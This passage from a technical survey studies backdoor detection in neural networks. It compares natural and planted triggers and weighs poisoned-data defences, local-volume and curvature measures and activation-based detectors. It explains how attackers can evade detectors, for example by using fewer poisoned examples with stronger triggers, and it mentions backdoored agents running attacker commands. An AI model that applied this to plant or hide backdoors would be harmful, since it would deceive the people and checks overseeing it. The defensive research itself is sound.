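Later searches have had mixed results. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports triggers that worked 81% of the time on a clean classifier of handwritten digits, 74% on traffic signs and 90% on faces. In *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues looked for natural triggers in language models that process computer code, such as variable names that make a model judge defective code to be sound. These triggers worked between about 1% and 74% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for planted triggers. In two models with about a billion parameters, small by current standards, triggers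 meant to reverse a word in the model's summary of a program worked only 5% to 7% of the time on average.

According to Chen and colleagues, the triggers of natural backdoors reflect correlations in the training data, whereas universal perturbations come from optimisation. Some of their examples fit this account. When a user searched for code to "Read credentials from file", renaming a variable to `filename` moved an insecure piece of code from sixth place to second, and that word appears in 3.7% of the training set. But they found their natural triggers by optimisation too, and one of them was `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`. "Choice" never appears in the relevant dataset and "Token" appears in only two samples, so a learned correlation with those words is unlikely to explain the trigger.

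Tao and colleagues have better evidence that the training data matter. They built triggers using three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on other networks with different architectures. Most worked more than 70% of the time, and the weakest changed about half of the answers. Networks trained on the same images apparently learn some of the same exploitable patterns.

### The trigger as a feature of the data

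In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can tell a planted trigger from a naturally occurring feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers to an image makes a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to label it "deer". To show that a planted trigger can look as natural as these features, they pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures without changing the labels. The resulting networks were more likely to label a picture "cat" if it contained a hat.

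Their argument is against defences that look for poisoned examples as outliers in a training set. Finding outliers requires a description of normal data, and no adequate formal description of natural images exists. A cat in a hat is a plausible picture with a correct label, so a defence needs some further reason to flag it. Existing defences rely on assumptions, for instance that triggers are small, that poisoned examples produce distinctive activations, or that training on them doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. An attacker who knows the assumption can design a backdoor that violates it.

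Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature $\phi$ is anything an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin by which networks favour the given label on examples with the feature, when $k$ other examples with that feature were in their training data. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

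$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

They assume that the trigger is stronger than every other feature found in equally many examples. A successful attack has to raise $g_\phi$ from a low value to a high one, so the trigger must be strong at some $k along the way. They argue that a stronger feature would make a better trigger, and that there would then be no reason to single out the planted one in a defence.

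To measure strength, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set. They compared these networks to estimate how much including each training example changed the output on every other example. Poisoned examples reinforce each other because they all teach the same rule, so the method looks for a group whose members have large effects on one another. An exact search is impractical, so they ran an approximate search many times, scored each example by how often it was in the chosen group, removed the top-scoring 10% and trained a new network on the rest.

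They tested this on eight attacks. The scores separated poisoned from clean examples with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.96. Before the defence, networks classified between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly, depending on the attack. Afterwards, they classified 83% to 85% correctly, but accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

One attack showed a weakness in the assumption. It poisoned 5% of the data, but half of that was enough to teach the network the trigger fully, so one more poisoned example had almost no effect. The trigger's strength measured at that point was close to zero, and using it to identify the poisoned examples gave an AUROC of only 0.61. Training on random 30% subsets of the data raised the AUROC to 0.99. A defender who doesn't know how many examples are poisoned may measure a trigger's strength at the wrong $k$, even if the trigger is very strong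 at another.

The method also can't establish whether an attack took place. Every dataset has a strongest feature, and the procedure removes the top 10% whether or not anyone poisoned the data. All eight experiments used poisoned datasets. The claim that there is no reason to remove a planted trigger rather than a natural feature is also doubtful, because a natural feature may be useful evidence, as antlers are for deer, while an attacker already knows the planted trigger and intends to use it.

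The paper supports its broader argument with examples, since its theorems are about the detection method. The argument is convincing for poisoned images with correct labels. The more common attack also changes the labels, and a person can see that "dog" is the wrong label for a picture of a horse. Relying on that judgement adds an assumption about the data, but it is easy to accept.

### One watermark, two histories

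In an invented example, a training set has 10,000 animal photographs, including 1,000 of horses. A small logo appears in the corner of 200 horse photographs and nowhere else. The trained network is accurate on ordinary pictures, but if someone adds the logo to a picture of another animal, the network labels the picture "horse" 95% of the time.

Suppose that the 200 photographs came from an agency that specialises in horses and stamps its logo on everything it sells. The logo is then a spurious feature, one that goes with a label in the training data but has nothing to do with the class. Now suppose instead that an attacker stamped the same logo on the same 200 photographs to create a trigger. The image files are identical. With the same random seed and the same software, training ends at the same parameters $\theta$, so the likelihood ratio is

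$$\frac{\Pr(\theta \mid \text{attacker})}{\Pr(\theta \mid \text{agency})} = 1.$$

A defender therefore can't tell the two histories apart by examining the weights, outputs and activations. They need other evidence of where the logo came from, such as the agency's records or an older copy of the photographs without the logo.

The result changes if the attacker stamps the logo on 200 cats and labels them "horse". The labels are visibly wrong, and the network may respond more strongly to the logo because the logo has to outweigh a visible cat. Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments suggest that it would. With 1.5% of the training set poisoned, two attacks that changed the labels reduced accuracy on triggered images to 20% and 50%, while one that kept the correct labels reduced it only to 76%.

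### Differences a detector can measure

Once someone has found a trigger, its reliability is easy to measure. Reese and colleagues optimised patches of several sizes against clean and backdoored TrojAI networks that recognise traffic signs. Large patches worked well on both. The planted triggers worked almost every time, but optimised patches of about the same size never exceeded 80% success unless they had rediscovered a planted trigger.

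Tao and colleagues found higher rates, so this gap doesn't hold everywhere. The TrojAI team had trained its traffic-sign networks to resist altered images to varying degrees, and its patches had to work through simulated rain and fog. A planted trigger can also be unreliable, as the rare-character trigger was in Hu and colleagues' largest agent after post-training. A reliable trigger is therefore more likely to have been planted, but reliability alone can't establish whether it was.

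The TrojAI team concluded that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to interfere with the programme's scores. But the round they tested was poorly suited to finding such interference, because only 1 of its 108 clean networks was misjudged by at least half the teams. In other rounds, the share of clean networks misjudged by at least half the teams reached 14%. Tao and colleagues report that *EX-RAY* (2021), which proposes a way to separate planted backdoors from natural features, found that natural backdoors caused many false alarms.

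A planted trigger can be larger or smaller than a natural one. The natural ImageNet patch was about a fifth the area of the planted one, so a rule that treats the smaller trigger as the planted one would have chosen the wrong network. In the cryptographic constructions of *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), the planted change is far smaller than the natural one. For an input of $d$ numbers, its size is about $d^{\epsilon}$ for some small $\epsilon$, compared with about $\sqrt{d}$ for natural adversarial examples. If $d$ is 10,000 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, these sizes are about 2.5 and 100. But using such a backdoor requires a secret key, so a defender can't expect to find the small change by searching.

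Whether a trigger is related to the target class is partly a matter of judgement. Antlers are evidence of a deer, while a yellow square is unrelated to a speed limit. The word "tomatoes" is also unrelated to whether a film is good, but nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues suggest comparing a network's error rates on images with and without a recorded attribute, while holding the true class fixed. In a classifier of satellite images, the time of day made a highly significant difference to errors on military facilities. But their score measures statistical significance, which grows with the number of images, so a high score can reflect a small effect. It also covers only recorded attributes.

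Another test is to try the recovered trigger on a clean network trained independently on similar data. If it works equally well there, the trigger is more likely to be a natural feature. If it fails, a planted backdoor becomes more likely, but some natural triggers are also specific to one network. The comparison is misleading if both training sets contain the same poisoned examples.

Activations may also help distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. Chen and colleagues found that inputs with planted triggers formed separate clusters in the deeper layers of a code model, while inputs with natural triggers stayed mixed with clean inputs. But they tested only two ways of planting a backdoor, and Khaddaj and colleagues point out that an attacker can design a backdoor that avoids this separation.

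### Where to draw the harmful region

If any wrong answer counts as harmful and every trigger in Tao and colleagues' search is allowed, all 56 models they downloaded are in the harmful region $H$. $P(H)$ would then be close to 1 for ordinary training, and a defender would learn almost nothing from finding that a network is in $H$.

Restricting $H$ to deliberately backdoored networks creates a different problem, because the watermark network would be in $H$ if an attacker had added the logo and outside it if the agency had, even though its parameters would be the same. A region of parameter space has to include or exclude a point regardless of how training reached it. Reese and colleagues write "natural vulnerability" instead of "natural trojan" because "trojan" implies intent. Intent is a fact about the training process, so it can distinguish the hypotheses that a defender compares but can't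 define the boundary of $H$.

A usable definition must specify which triggers are allowed, how often they must work and which behaviours count as harmful. Suppose $H$ includes only image classifiers with a patch that covers less than 1% of the picture and works at least 99% of the time. This excludes the clean ImageNet network with the 0.9% patch, whose success rate was 93.8%. But the planted patch that covered 4.6% of the picture would also be too large to qualify a network for $H$.

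Limiting the harmful behaviours may work better. Many clean classifiers can be made to misread a picture, but in Hu and colleagues' tests, agents trained without poison never issued the attacker's command. Those tests used the planted triggers, so another input might still produce the command. If a clean agent did run a destructive command whenever a certain file name appeared, its owner would need to repair it no matter who was responsible. Retraining can weaken some natural triggers. Tao and colleagues retrained one network on triggers they had found, which reduced the success rate of patches from 95% to 27% and lowered accuracy by two percentage points.

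If $H$ is defined by behaviour, whether a network belongs to $H$ depends only on its parameters. But a defender has to rule out every allowed trigger to prove that a network is outside $H$.

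## Do backdoored networks sit in smaller or sharper regions of parameter space?

A defender who can't test every allowed trigger might look for a sign of the backdoor in the network's parameters. Any trained network has a neighbourhood of parameter settings that produce almost the same behaviour. A backdoored network might have a smaller or more steeply curved neighbourhood than a clean one, because its weights have to encode an extra rule.

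Nobody has yet shown that backdoored networks reliably sit in smaller or sharper regions of parameter space. Networks trained on mislabelled examples do have smaller neighbourhoods, but those networks have no trigger. The few studies that measured the curvature of networks with real triggers disagree about whether backdoors increase or decrease it.

### The volume hypothesis

Training usually ends near a minimum, a point where small changes to the weights no longer lower the loss. A minimum is flat if the weights can move far from it before the loss rises much, and sharp if they can't. Over many dimensions, small differences in flatness become large differences in volume. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that a minimum twice as wide in each of $N$ directions has $2^N$ times the volume.

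Under the volume hypothesis, this explains why trained networks do well on new inputs. The hypothesis is that simple functions fill more of parameter space than complicated ones, and that training ends up in a given low-loss region with probability roughly proportional to the region's size. Scherlis and Belrose cite an experiment in which Chiang and colleagues, instead of using gradient descent, drew weights at random until a draw reached a low training loss. On very simple tasks, the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones.

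Let $\mu_0(A)$ be the probability that the random starting weights fall in a region $A$, and let $\bar f_A$ be the average factor by which training raises the probability density there. Training then ends in $A$ with probability $\mu_0(A)\,\bar f_A$, and for two regions

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \log\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)} + \log\frac{\bar f_A}{\bar f_B}.$$

If both regions have a low training loss, the volume hypothesis predicts that the first term on the right outweighs the second. Scherlis and Belrose endorse the hypothesis only for comparing regions. Within a region, ordinary training narrows the distribution much faster along steep directions than along flat ones, so training doesn't sample the region evenly.

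If backdoored networks occupy little volume in parameter space, training on clean data should rarely produce one. When training on poisoned data does produce one, a defender might be able to recognise it by the small volume of its region.

### How to measure a neighbourhood

Scherlis and Belrose start from the trained weights, which they call the anchor. As in their estimate for Pythia 31M, they count other weights as similar if the average KL divergence from the anchor is below 0.01 nats, which can be checked without labels. The neighbourhood is the largest star domain in which the divergence stays below this threshold, where a star domain is a region that contains the straight line from the anchor to each of its points.

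To find the size of this shape, they move away from the anchor in a random direction $u$ and use a binary search to find the distance $r(u)$ at which the divergence reaches the threshold. In $n$ dimensions, the volume is

$$\mathrm{vol}(S) = \frac{|\mathbb{S}^{n-1}|}{n}\;\mathbb{E}_u\bigl[r(u)^n\bigr],$$

where $|\mathbb{S}^{n-1}|$ is the surface area of a ball of radius 1. In two dimensions, this is $\pi$ times the average squared radius.

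The neighbourhood extends without limit in some directions. In a classifier of handwritten digits, for instance, some pixels were blank in every test image, so the weights attached to them could take any value without leaving the neighbourhood. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each part of the neighbourhood by its probability under the initialisation distribution, which keeps the total finite. This total, the local volume, is the probability that a random draw from that distribution lands in the neighbourhood.

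The average in the formula is very hard to estimate by sampling. In a network with 31 million parameters, if $r$ is 1% longer in one direction than in another, $r^n$ is about $10^{134{,}000}$ times larger. The average therefore depends almost entirely on the rare directions in which $r$ is longest, which a sample of a thousand directions is unlikely to include.

For example, suppose an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions has radius 1 along half of its main axes and 100 along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball of radius 10, the geometric mean. But a random direction has components along all the axes, and the short axes limit how far it extends, so it nearly always meets the surface about 1.41 from the center. A volume estimate based on random directions is therefore too small by about 850 orders of magnitude. For real networks, Scherlis and Belrose put the shortfall in the millions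 of orders of magnitude.

Their remedy, preconditioning, stretches the random directions towards the flatter parts of the neighbourhood, then corrects for the stretch to keep the estimator unbiased. The ideal stretch depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes curvature in every direction. For a perfect ellipsoid, stretching by the inverse square root of the Hessian gives the exact volume from a single sample. The full Hessian is impractical to compute for a large network, so they use the running average of each weight's squared gradient, which Adam, a common optimiser, keeps during training, as a rough estimate of the curvature along that weight.

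Preconditioning raised the estimate for Pythia 31M far above what more ordinary samples could plausibly have achieved. But on a network with 4,810 parameters, the full Hessian gave little improvement, while approximations that treat each weight separately worked well. Scherlis and Belrose found this surprising and offer only a tentative explanation.

The probability that an estimate exceeds the true volume by $m$ orders of magnitude is at most $10^{-m}$, so a larger estimate is nearly always a better one. Each estimate is therefore a reliable lower bound, but comparing two lower bounds does not establish which true volume is larger. A preconditioning method might suit one network better than another, so Scherlis and Belrose also report the results without preconditioning.

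### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory describes a region by how fast its volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Let $V(c)$ be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within $c$ of the minimum. As $c$ approaches zero,

$$V(c) \sim c^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. With two parameters and a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the region is a disc with area $\pi c$, so $\lambda = 1$. With a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^4$, the second direction is flatter near the minimum and $\lambda = 3/4$. If the loss is $w_1^2$ and $w_2$ can take any value in a fixed range, $\lambda = 1/2$. In general, $\lambda$ equals half the number of parameters if the loss curves in every direction, and it is lower if some directions are flatter. It is roughly a measure of how many parameters the solution needs to hold in place, which is why Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues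 treat it as a measure of complexity.

The coefficient $\lambda$ measures how fast a neighbourhood's volume shrinks as the loss tolerance falls, not how large the neighbourhood is. The losses $w^2$ and $100w^2$ both have $\lambda = 1/2$, but the second has a neighbourhood ten times narrower at every tolerance. A backdoor could therefore shrink a network's neighbourhood without changing $\lambda$.

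Researchers estimate $\lambda$ with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to gradient descent so that the weights move around near the trained solution. They have used these estimates to follow how language models develop during training, but there seem to be no published estimates for networks with triggered backdoors. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* agenda lists as open the related question of whether learning coefficients tracked during training can predict changes in a model's capability or honesty.

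### Mislabelled data shrink the neighbourhood

The experiments closest to a test of volume use "poisoned" networks, but the word means something different in this literature than in studies of backdoors. Scherlis and Belrose trained two ConvNeXt image classifiers on CIFAR-10, each with 3.4 million parameters. For the second, poisoned network, they added a term to the loss that rewarded poor performance on held-out images. This network fitted its ordinary training images but did badly on new ones.

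The poisoned network also had a smaller local volume, with or without preconditioning. The difference appeared even when behaviour was measured only on clean training images, where the two networks performed indistinguishably. This is encouraging for defenders, who also have to find a fault that ordinary inputs don't expose. But the experiment compared only one network of each kind, and the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training. Its volume fell below the other network's at around step 30,000, when their performance on new images diverged.

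In a broader test, Fan and colleagues trained networks on 6,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 5,000 from CIFAR-10, with varying numbers of incorrectly labelled examples added. They defined a network's neighbourhood as every point reachable from it in a straight line along which the training loss stayed below 0.1. They searched 500 random directions for each measurement and repeated the experiments with different random seeds.

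Adding mislabelled examples equal to about 3% of the original set was enough to produce noticeably smaller volumes. For some seeds on CIFAR-10, small amounts of mislabelled data didn't have this effect, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the networks' low test accuracy and to numerical error. Some seeds also gave identical volumes, probably because the measurement was too coarse to separate them.

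These networks differ from backdoored ones in two ways. They fail on ordinary new inputs, so a defender could find the fault with a standard accuracy test. They also have to memorise many separate exceptions. In the MNIST experiment, 3% amounts to 180 images. If each wrong label were chosen at random from nine digits, specifying them all would take about 570 bits, and the total would grow with every image. A planted trigger is a single rule that covers every poisoned example, so doubling the number of examples needn't make the rule more complicated.

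Training on correctly labelled data also shrinks the neighbourhood. In the same study, volumes almost always fell as the training set grew, although mislabelled examples reduced them more than the same number of correct ones. On MNIST, a network trained on all 60,000 images reached 97.7% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for one trained on 60. When Fan and colleagues measured both networks' neighbourhoods using the loss on those 60 images, the more accurate network had the smaller one. A small volume can therefore mean that a network has learned more, including useful things.

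Ordinary training choices also affect volume. Larger batches (groups of examples processed together in training) led to smaller volumes, while an optimiser that seeks flat minima produced larger ones. In networks learning modular arithmetic, volume fell steadily during long training as test accuracy rose sharply.

### The curvature of networks with real triggers

Several studies measured curvature in networks with triggered backdoors. They report the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the steepest direction, and often the trace, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. If the loss is quadratic near the minimum and curves upwards in every direction, then

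$$V(c) \propto \frac{c^{\,n/2}}{\sqrt{\det H}},$$

where the determinant $\det H$ is the product of all $n$ eigenvalues. A network can have a much steeper steepest direction but almost the same volume. Making one eigenvalue 100 times larger reduces the volume by a factor of ten, which is tiny next to the millions of orders of magnitude in estimates for whole networks.

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) make the clearest claim that backdoored networks are sharper, in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*. They trained PreActResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned and computed the Hessian on clean training images. The backdoored network in their main comparison had a wider range of eigenvalues than a benign one. Across four backdoored networks, the largest eigenvalue ranged from 564 to 716.

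The same team tracked the largest eigenvalue through training for four attacks in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024). The gap between benign and backdoored networks became prominent as training neared convergence. They attribute the gap to backdoored networks having to learn two data distributions, clean and poisoned. Their supporting theorem compares only upper bounds on curvature, and a higher bound doesn't prove that the actual curvature is higher.

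In the 2023 experiments, curvature also fell when a backdoor was removed. Fine-tuning an entire network on clean images reduced its largest eigenvalue from 574 to 4.4 and its attack success rate from 100% to 4.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning of only the last layer left them at 556 and 98%. These results suggest a link between backdoors and curvature, but the same fine-tuning might also flatten a clean network, in which case the drop would not be specific to backdoors.

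*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, used the same dataset, architecture and poisoning rate but reached a different conclusion. Most of its backdoored networks sat at points where the loss on clean images was relatively flat. On triggered images, flatness varied with the attack, and in some cases the loss was even flatter than on clean images. The two findings could be compatible, because a relatively flat network can still be somewhat sharper than a benign one.

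The results after backdoor removal are harder to reconcile. In an earlier version of *BackdoorBench*, the loss became sharper after some defences, particularly ABL and ANP. Karim and colleagues report the reverse for ANP, which prunes suspicious neurons. In one network, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian fell from 574 to 8.4. The same version of *BackdoorBench* concludes that the Hessian is of little use for measuring sharpness.

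*CLIBE* (2024) reports flatter loss around backdoored language classifiers. It compared ten benign and ten backdoored models after perturbing them, and found significantly smaller eigenvalues in the backdoored models, using about 1.8 million of the weights. However, this test concerned how readily a perturbed model assigns inputs to the attacker's target label, not how its ordinary loss responds to changes in the weights.

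*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found lower curvature in networks backdoored by directly editing their weights than in networks backdoored by poisoned data. A curvature threshold that detects poisoned networks could therefore miss edited ones.

### Why clean inputs may not reveal the rule

Theory also gives a reason to doubt that measurements on clean inputs would reveal much. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, argue that a stealthy backdoor has to lie mostly in the flat directions of the clean loss, where the weights can change without affecting the network's ordinary predictions. A backdoor that relied on steep directions, where small changes alter those predictions, would damage clean accuracy. The researchers tested this idea in a toy model. Real backdoors can reduce accuracy somewhat, as those in the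 traffic-sign networks did, so such backdoors may lie partly in steep directions.

If the argument is right, the backdoor has little effect on a neighbourhood measured on clean inputs. Changing the weights that carry the hidden rule barely changes the network's behaviour on those inputs, so the neighbourhood of a backdoored network can include networks in which the trigger no longer works. The rule would restrict the neighbourhood much more if the measurement included triggered inputs, but a defender doesn't usually have them.

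Keenan and colleagues use this geometry to judge individual inputs. Their detector samples many parameter settings near the trained ones, with the same type of sampler used to estimate $\lambda$. At each setting, it records the loss on some trusted inputs and on the input under test. The losses on ordinary inputs tend to rise and fall together, while the loss on a triggered input doesn't move with them. On several kinds of backdoored language model, the detector's AUROC was at least 0.98. But the detector needs an input that contains the trigger, so this result doesn't show that a whole model would look unusual before its trigger appeared.

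Mode connectivity is another reason to doubt that backdoored networks occupy an isolated region. Networks from separate training runs can often be joined by a curved path through parameter space along which the loss stays low. Mode connectivity repair, which Zhao and colleagues used in 2020 to remove backdoors, uses a small set of clean data to fit a low-loss path between two networks, then selects a network partway along it.

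In comparisons by Karim and colleagues, this method reduced the attack success rate on a classifier of video clips from 81.3% to 23.5% and accuracy from 75.6% to 68.3%. On a classifier of three-dimensional shapes, it reduced the attack success rate from 98.6% to 14.8% and accuracy from 89.1% to 81.2%. The method found networks that had lost most of the backdoor and kept most of their accuracy, but this doesn't show that the shape of a path can identify a backdoored network. The star-shaped neighbourhoods in the volume experiments would miss such paths because they include only points reachable in a straight line.

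### A 47-bit trigger in a billion-bit network

An illustrative calculation shows how small the effect of a trigger could be. An event with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of information. Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for Pythia 31M, 1 in $10^{3.6\times10^8}$, corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits. Suppose that an attacker picks a trigger of three tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. Naming it takes

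$$3\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 47 \text{ bits},$$

or about one part in 25 million of the total. If a backdoor reduced the local volume by exactly this amount, the reduction would be about 14 orders of magnitude out of 360 million.

The table compares 47 bits with other differences. The MNIST figures are calculated from Fan and colleagues' results for a network with about 235,000 parameters. In that network, the longest measured radius shrank in proportion to n^−0.18, where n is the size of the training set.

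| Difference in log volume | Approximate size in bits |
|---|---|
| Naming a random three-token trigger | 47 |
| Training the MNIST network on 1% more correct data | 620 |
| A 1% error in the longest radius of the MNIST network | 3,400 |
| Rounding in the published exponent for Pythia 31M | up to 17 million |
| Whole estimate for Pythia 31M | 1.2 billion |

The total for Pythia is suspiciously large, at about 39 bits per parameter, which is more than the 32 bits used to store a standard number. The estimator probably understates the volume, and some of the total may come from weights that training moved far from their usual starting values.

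A backdoor could shrink the parameter region by much more than 47 bits, because the network also has to recognise the trigger and produce the behaviour. Halving the allowed range of one weight shrinks the region by one bit, so a backdoor that did this to 10,000 weights would shrink it by 10,000 bits. But a network that can already recognise the tokens and produce the behaviour may need only a small link between them. The reduction has to be measured, and the measurement must include triggered inputs to capture all of it.

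Whether a defender could see the difference depends on how much the measurement varies among clean networks. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the measured log volume, which combines variation between seeds with estimator error:

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{estimator}}^2.$$

Suppose the values for clean and backdoored networks both follow a bell curve with this standard deviation. To catch 90% of backdoored networks with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the two averages must be about $4.4\sigma$ apart. For a difference of 47 bits, $\sigma$ could be no more than 11 bits, or about three orders of magnitude. In a network with 31 million parameters, an error of about one part in a million in every radius would produce an error as large as the 47-bit difference. Individual samples in Scherlis and Belrose's experiments vary by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude.

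Differences in volume can also come from the random seed. In Fan and colleagues' experiments on modular arithmetic and a simple two-dimensional classification problem, volume varied about as much between seeds as between networks trained on different amounts of data. The effect of the amount of data was clearer on MNIST and CIFAR-10. None of these experiments measured how much volume varies among backdoored networks, which a defender would need to know to calculate a likelihood ratio.

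Comparing the backdoored network with a clean one trained with the same architecture, seed, settings and amount of data would remove some of this variation. If the log volumes of the two networks have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. With $\sigma$ at 10,000 bits and a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation falls to about 1,400 bits. That is small enough to detect a backdoor that reduced the log volume by 10,000 bits, but not one that reduced it by 47. A correlation of 0.99 may also be optimistic, since small differences in the data can lead two training runs to different solutions.

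Comparing a fine-tuned model's volume with that of the published base model isn't enough, because fine-tuning on clean data may also change the volume. The defender would have to fine-tune the base model on a similar amount of trusted data and compare the two fine-tuned models. A developer checking her own pipeline could do this, but a buyer seldom knows how the model was trained. Researchers could at least use TrojAI's labelled networks to measure how much the volumes of clean and backdoored networks overlap.

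Scherlis and Belrose hope local volume will eventually help detect backdoors and scheming. They also suggest measuring it on narrow sets of inputs, such as mathematics problems, to see how much of the network's complexity a task requires. A defender who suspected a particular kind of trigger could include examples of it in the set. But if one of them activated the backdoor, the network's output would usually reveal it before she measured any volume.

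## What does learning a trigger change inside a network?

Training on poisoned examples usually gives a network an internal feature that responds to the trigger. A defender can look for traces of this feature without knowing the trigger. The network may assign far too many random inputs to the attacker's target class, or small changes to its weights may activate the backdoor. Three tests based on these traces caught about 97% to 100% of backdoored image classifiers in their developers' main experiments. But the traces come from the usual ways of making a backdoor, and a network can have a working backdoor without them.

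Measuring local volume and curvature on clean inputs can miss a rule that barely affects those inputs. The tests in this section instead disturb the network's activations or weights, which may set off the rule without the trigger.

### A neuron that detects the trigger

The clearest account of how such a feature forms comes from a model small enough to solve exactly. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, study a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes:

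$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c.$$

The sign of $f(x)$ determines the class of an input $x$. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second is the squared distance of the input along a direction $u$, multiplied by the curvature $\beta$. The clean examples form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each class, on opposite sides of the origin. An attacker takes a share $q$ of the positive examples, adds the same vector (the trigger) to each and labels them negative.

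Without poison, training sets $\beta$ to zero. The squared distance has the same distribution in both classes, so it doesn't help to separate them. Poisoned examples lie far out in the trigger's direction. If $u$ points that way, the square is large for triggered inputs and small for ordinary ones, so a negative $\beta$ sends triggered inputs to the attacker's class. The neuron is now a trigger detector. When $q$ is small and the trigger's direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes, its curvature is

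$$\beta \approx -\,q\,\frac{1+2S^2}{2(1+S^2)}\,A^2,$$

where $A$ is the size of the trigger and $S$ is the distance from the origin to the centre of each class, both measured in units of the noise within a class.

The detector forms only if $u$ overlaps with the trigger's direction. Some theories assume a linear regime, also called lazy training, in which features hardly move from their random starting directions. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 0.01 with the trigger, so the squared term barely responds to it. A network that learns its features can turn $u$ towards the trigger. Seddik and Seddik fix $u$ in the best direction to keep the mathematics exact, then check this assumption by training all the parameters together. With 10% of the positive class poisoned, the learned direction had an overlap of 0.95 with the trigger when $A$ was 4 and 0.64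 when $A$ was 16.

In this model, even a classifier in the linear regime can have a backdoor, without a trigger detector. Training tilts the linear term slightly against the trigger, and a strong enough trigger then pushes an input into the other class. When little of the data is poisoned, both regimes have the same maximum attack success rate, but they need triggers of different strengths to approach it. If the attacker poisons 100 times fewer examples, the linear classifier needs a trigger ten times stronger, while the neuron that learns its feature needs one only about three times stronger.

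When a detector does form, it changes the weights more than the accuracy. For small $q$, the curvature $\beta$ is proportional to $q$, while any change in clean accuracy is of order $q^2$. The squared distance is small for ordinary inputs, so the detector adds little to the output until the trigger appears. This fits Keenan and colleagues' argument that a stealthy backdoor lies mostly in flat directions of the clean loss.

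A stronger trigger doesn't always produce stronger curvature. With 1% of the positive class poisoned and $S = 1.5$, the paper's exact formula gives a curvature of about −0.030 for $A = 2$, −0.071 for $A = 5$ and −0.030 for $A = 10$. The square of a very strong trigger is so large that a slight curvature is enough. The formulas also imply that for a fixed attack success rate, the curvature shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{q}$, so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples and strengthens the trigger to compensate leaves about a tenth of the curvature.

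A defender can't find a backdoor in a real network just by searching for non-zero curvature. Curvature stands out here because the clean task doesn't need the squared term, whereas an image classifier relies on thousands of non-linear features. The evidence from real data is also limited. Seddik and Seddik took averages and covariances from image datasets, but they trained the neuron on artificial Gaussian data with those properties. On the version based on handwritten digits, with 1% poison, the attack success rate was 97% with the learned feature and 15% without it. Clean accuracy also differed, at 97% and 85%, which the theory doesn't predict. They also trained a neural network in both regimes, and it needed a smaller trigger when it learned its features.

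### The target class takes up more room

A classifier assigns every input, even noise, to some class. If training has made one class unusually easy to reach, the classifier may assign more of the noise to that class.

*ProP* (Ren and Li, 2024) added so much random noise to the activations in every layer that a network's predictions no longer depended on the input. Clean networks still predicted several classes, while backdoored ones predicted the target class almost every time. The paper scores this spread, and a score close to 0 means that one class dominates. On CIFAR-10, clean networks averaged 0.576, and networks with five kinds of backdoor averaged between 0 and 0.005. The gap was narrower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, where clean networks averaged 0.305 and one kind of backdoored network averaged 0.099. Each figure is an average over ten networks. With a threshold chosen empirically,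 the method detected every backdoored network.

The result depended heavily on the network's size. Ren and Li trained traffic-sign classifiers of different depths, all with the same type of backdoor. The average score was 0.253 with six convolutional layers, 0.066 with seven, 0.015 with eight and 0.003 with nine. The six-layer network had a backdoor too, but no class dominated to the same degree, so the backdoor alone can't explain the dominance.

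A newer test uses only the head, the last part of a network, which turns the internal representation $h$ of a picture into a score for each class. In the simplest case, the score for class $i$ is $w_i^\top h + b_i$. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, explain why a backdoor might alter the head. Suppose that the trigger shifts the representation by $\delta$. To send a picture of class $j$ to the target class $t$, the network needs

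$$(w_t-w_j)^\top h + (w_t-w_j)^\top \delta + (b_t-b_j) > 0.$$

The first term is usually negative because the picture belongs to class $j$, so the other two must outweigh it. Earlier research found that $\delta$ tends to be perpendicular to the features of clean pictures, which would make $w_t^\top\delta$ close to zero at first. Training can increase the target's score by lengthening $w_t$, turning it towards $\delta$, or raising $b_t$. Any of these changes can enlarge the region of representations that the head assigns to the target class.

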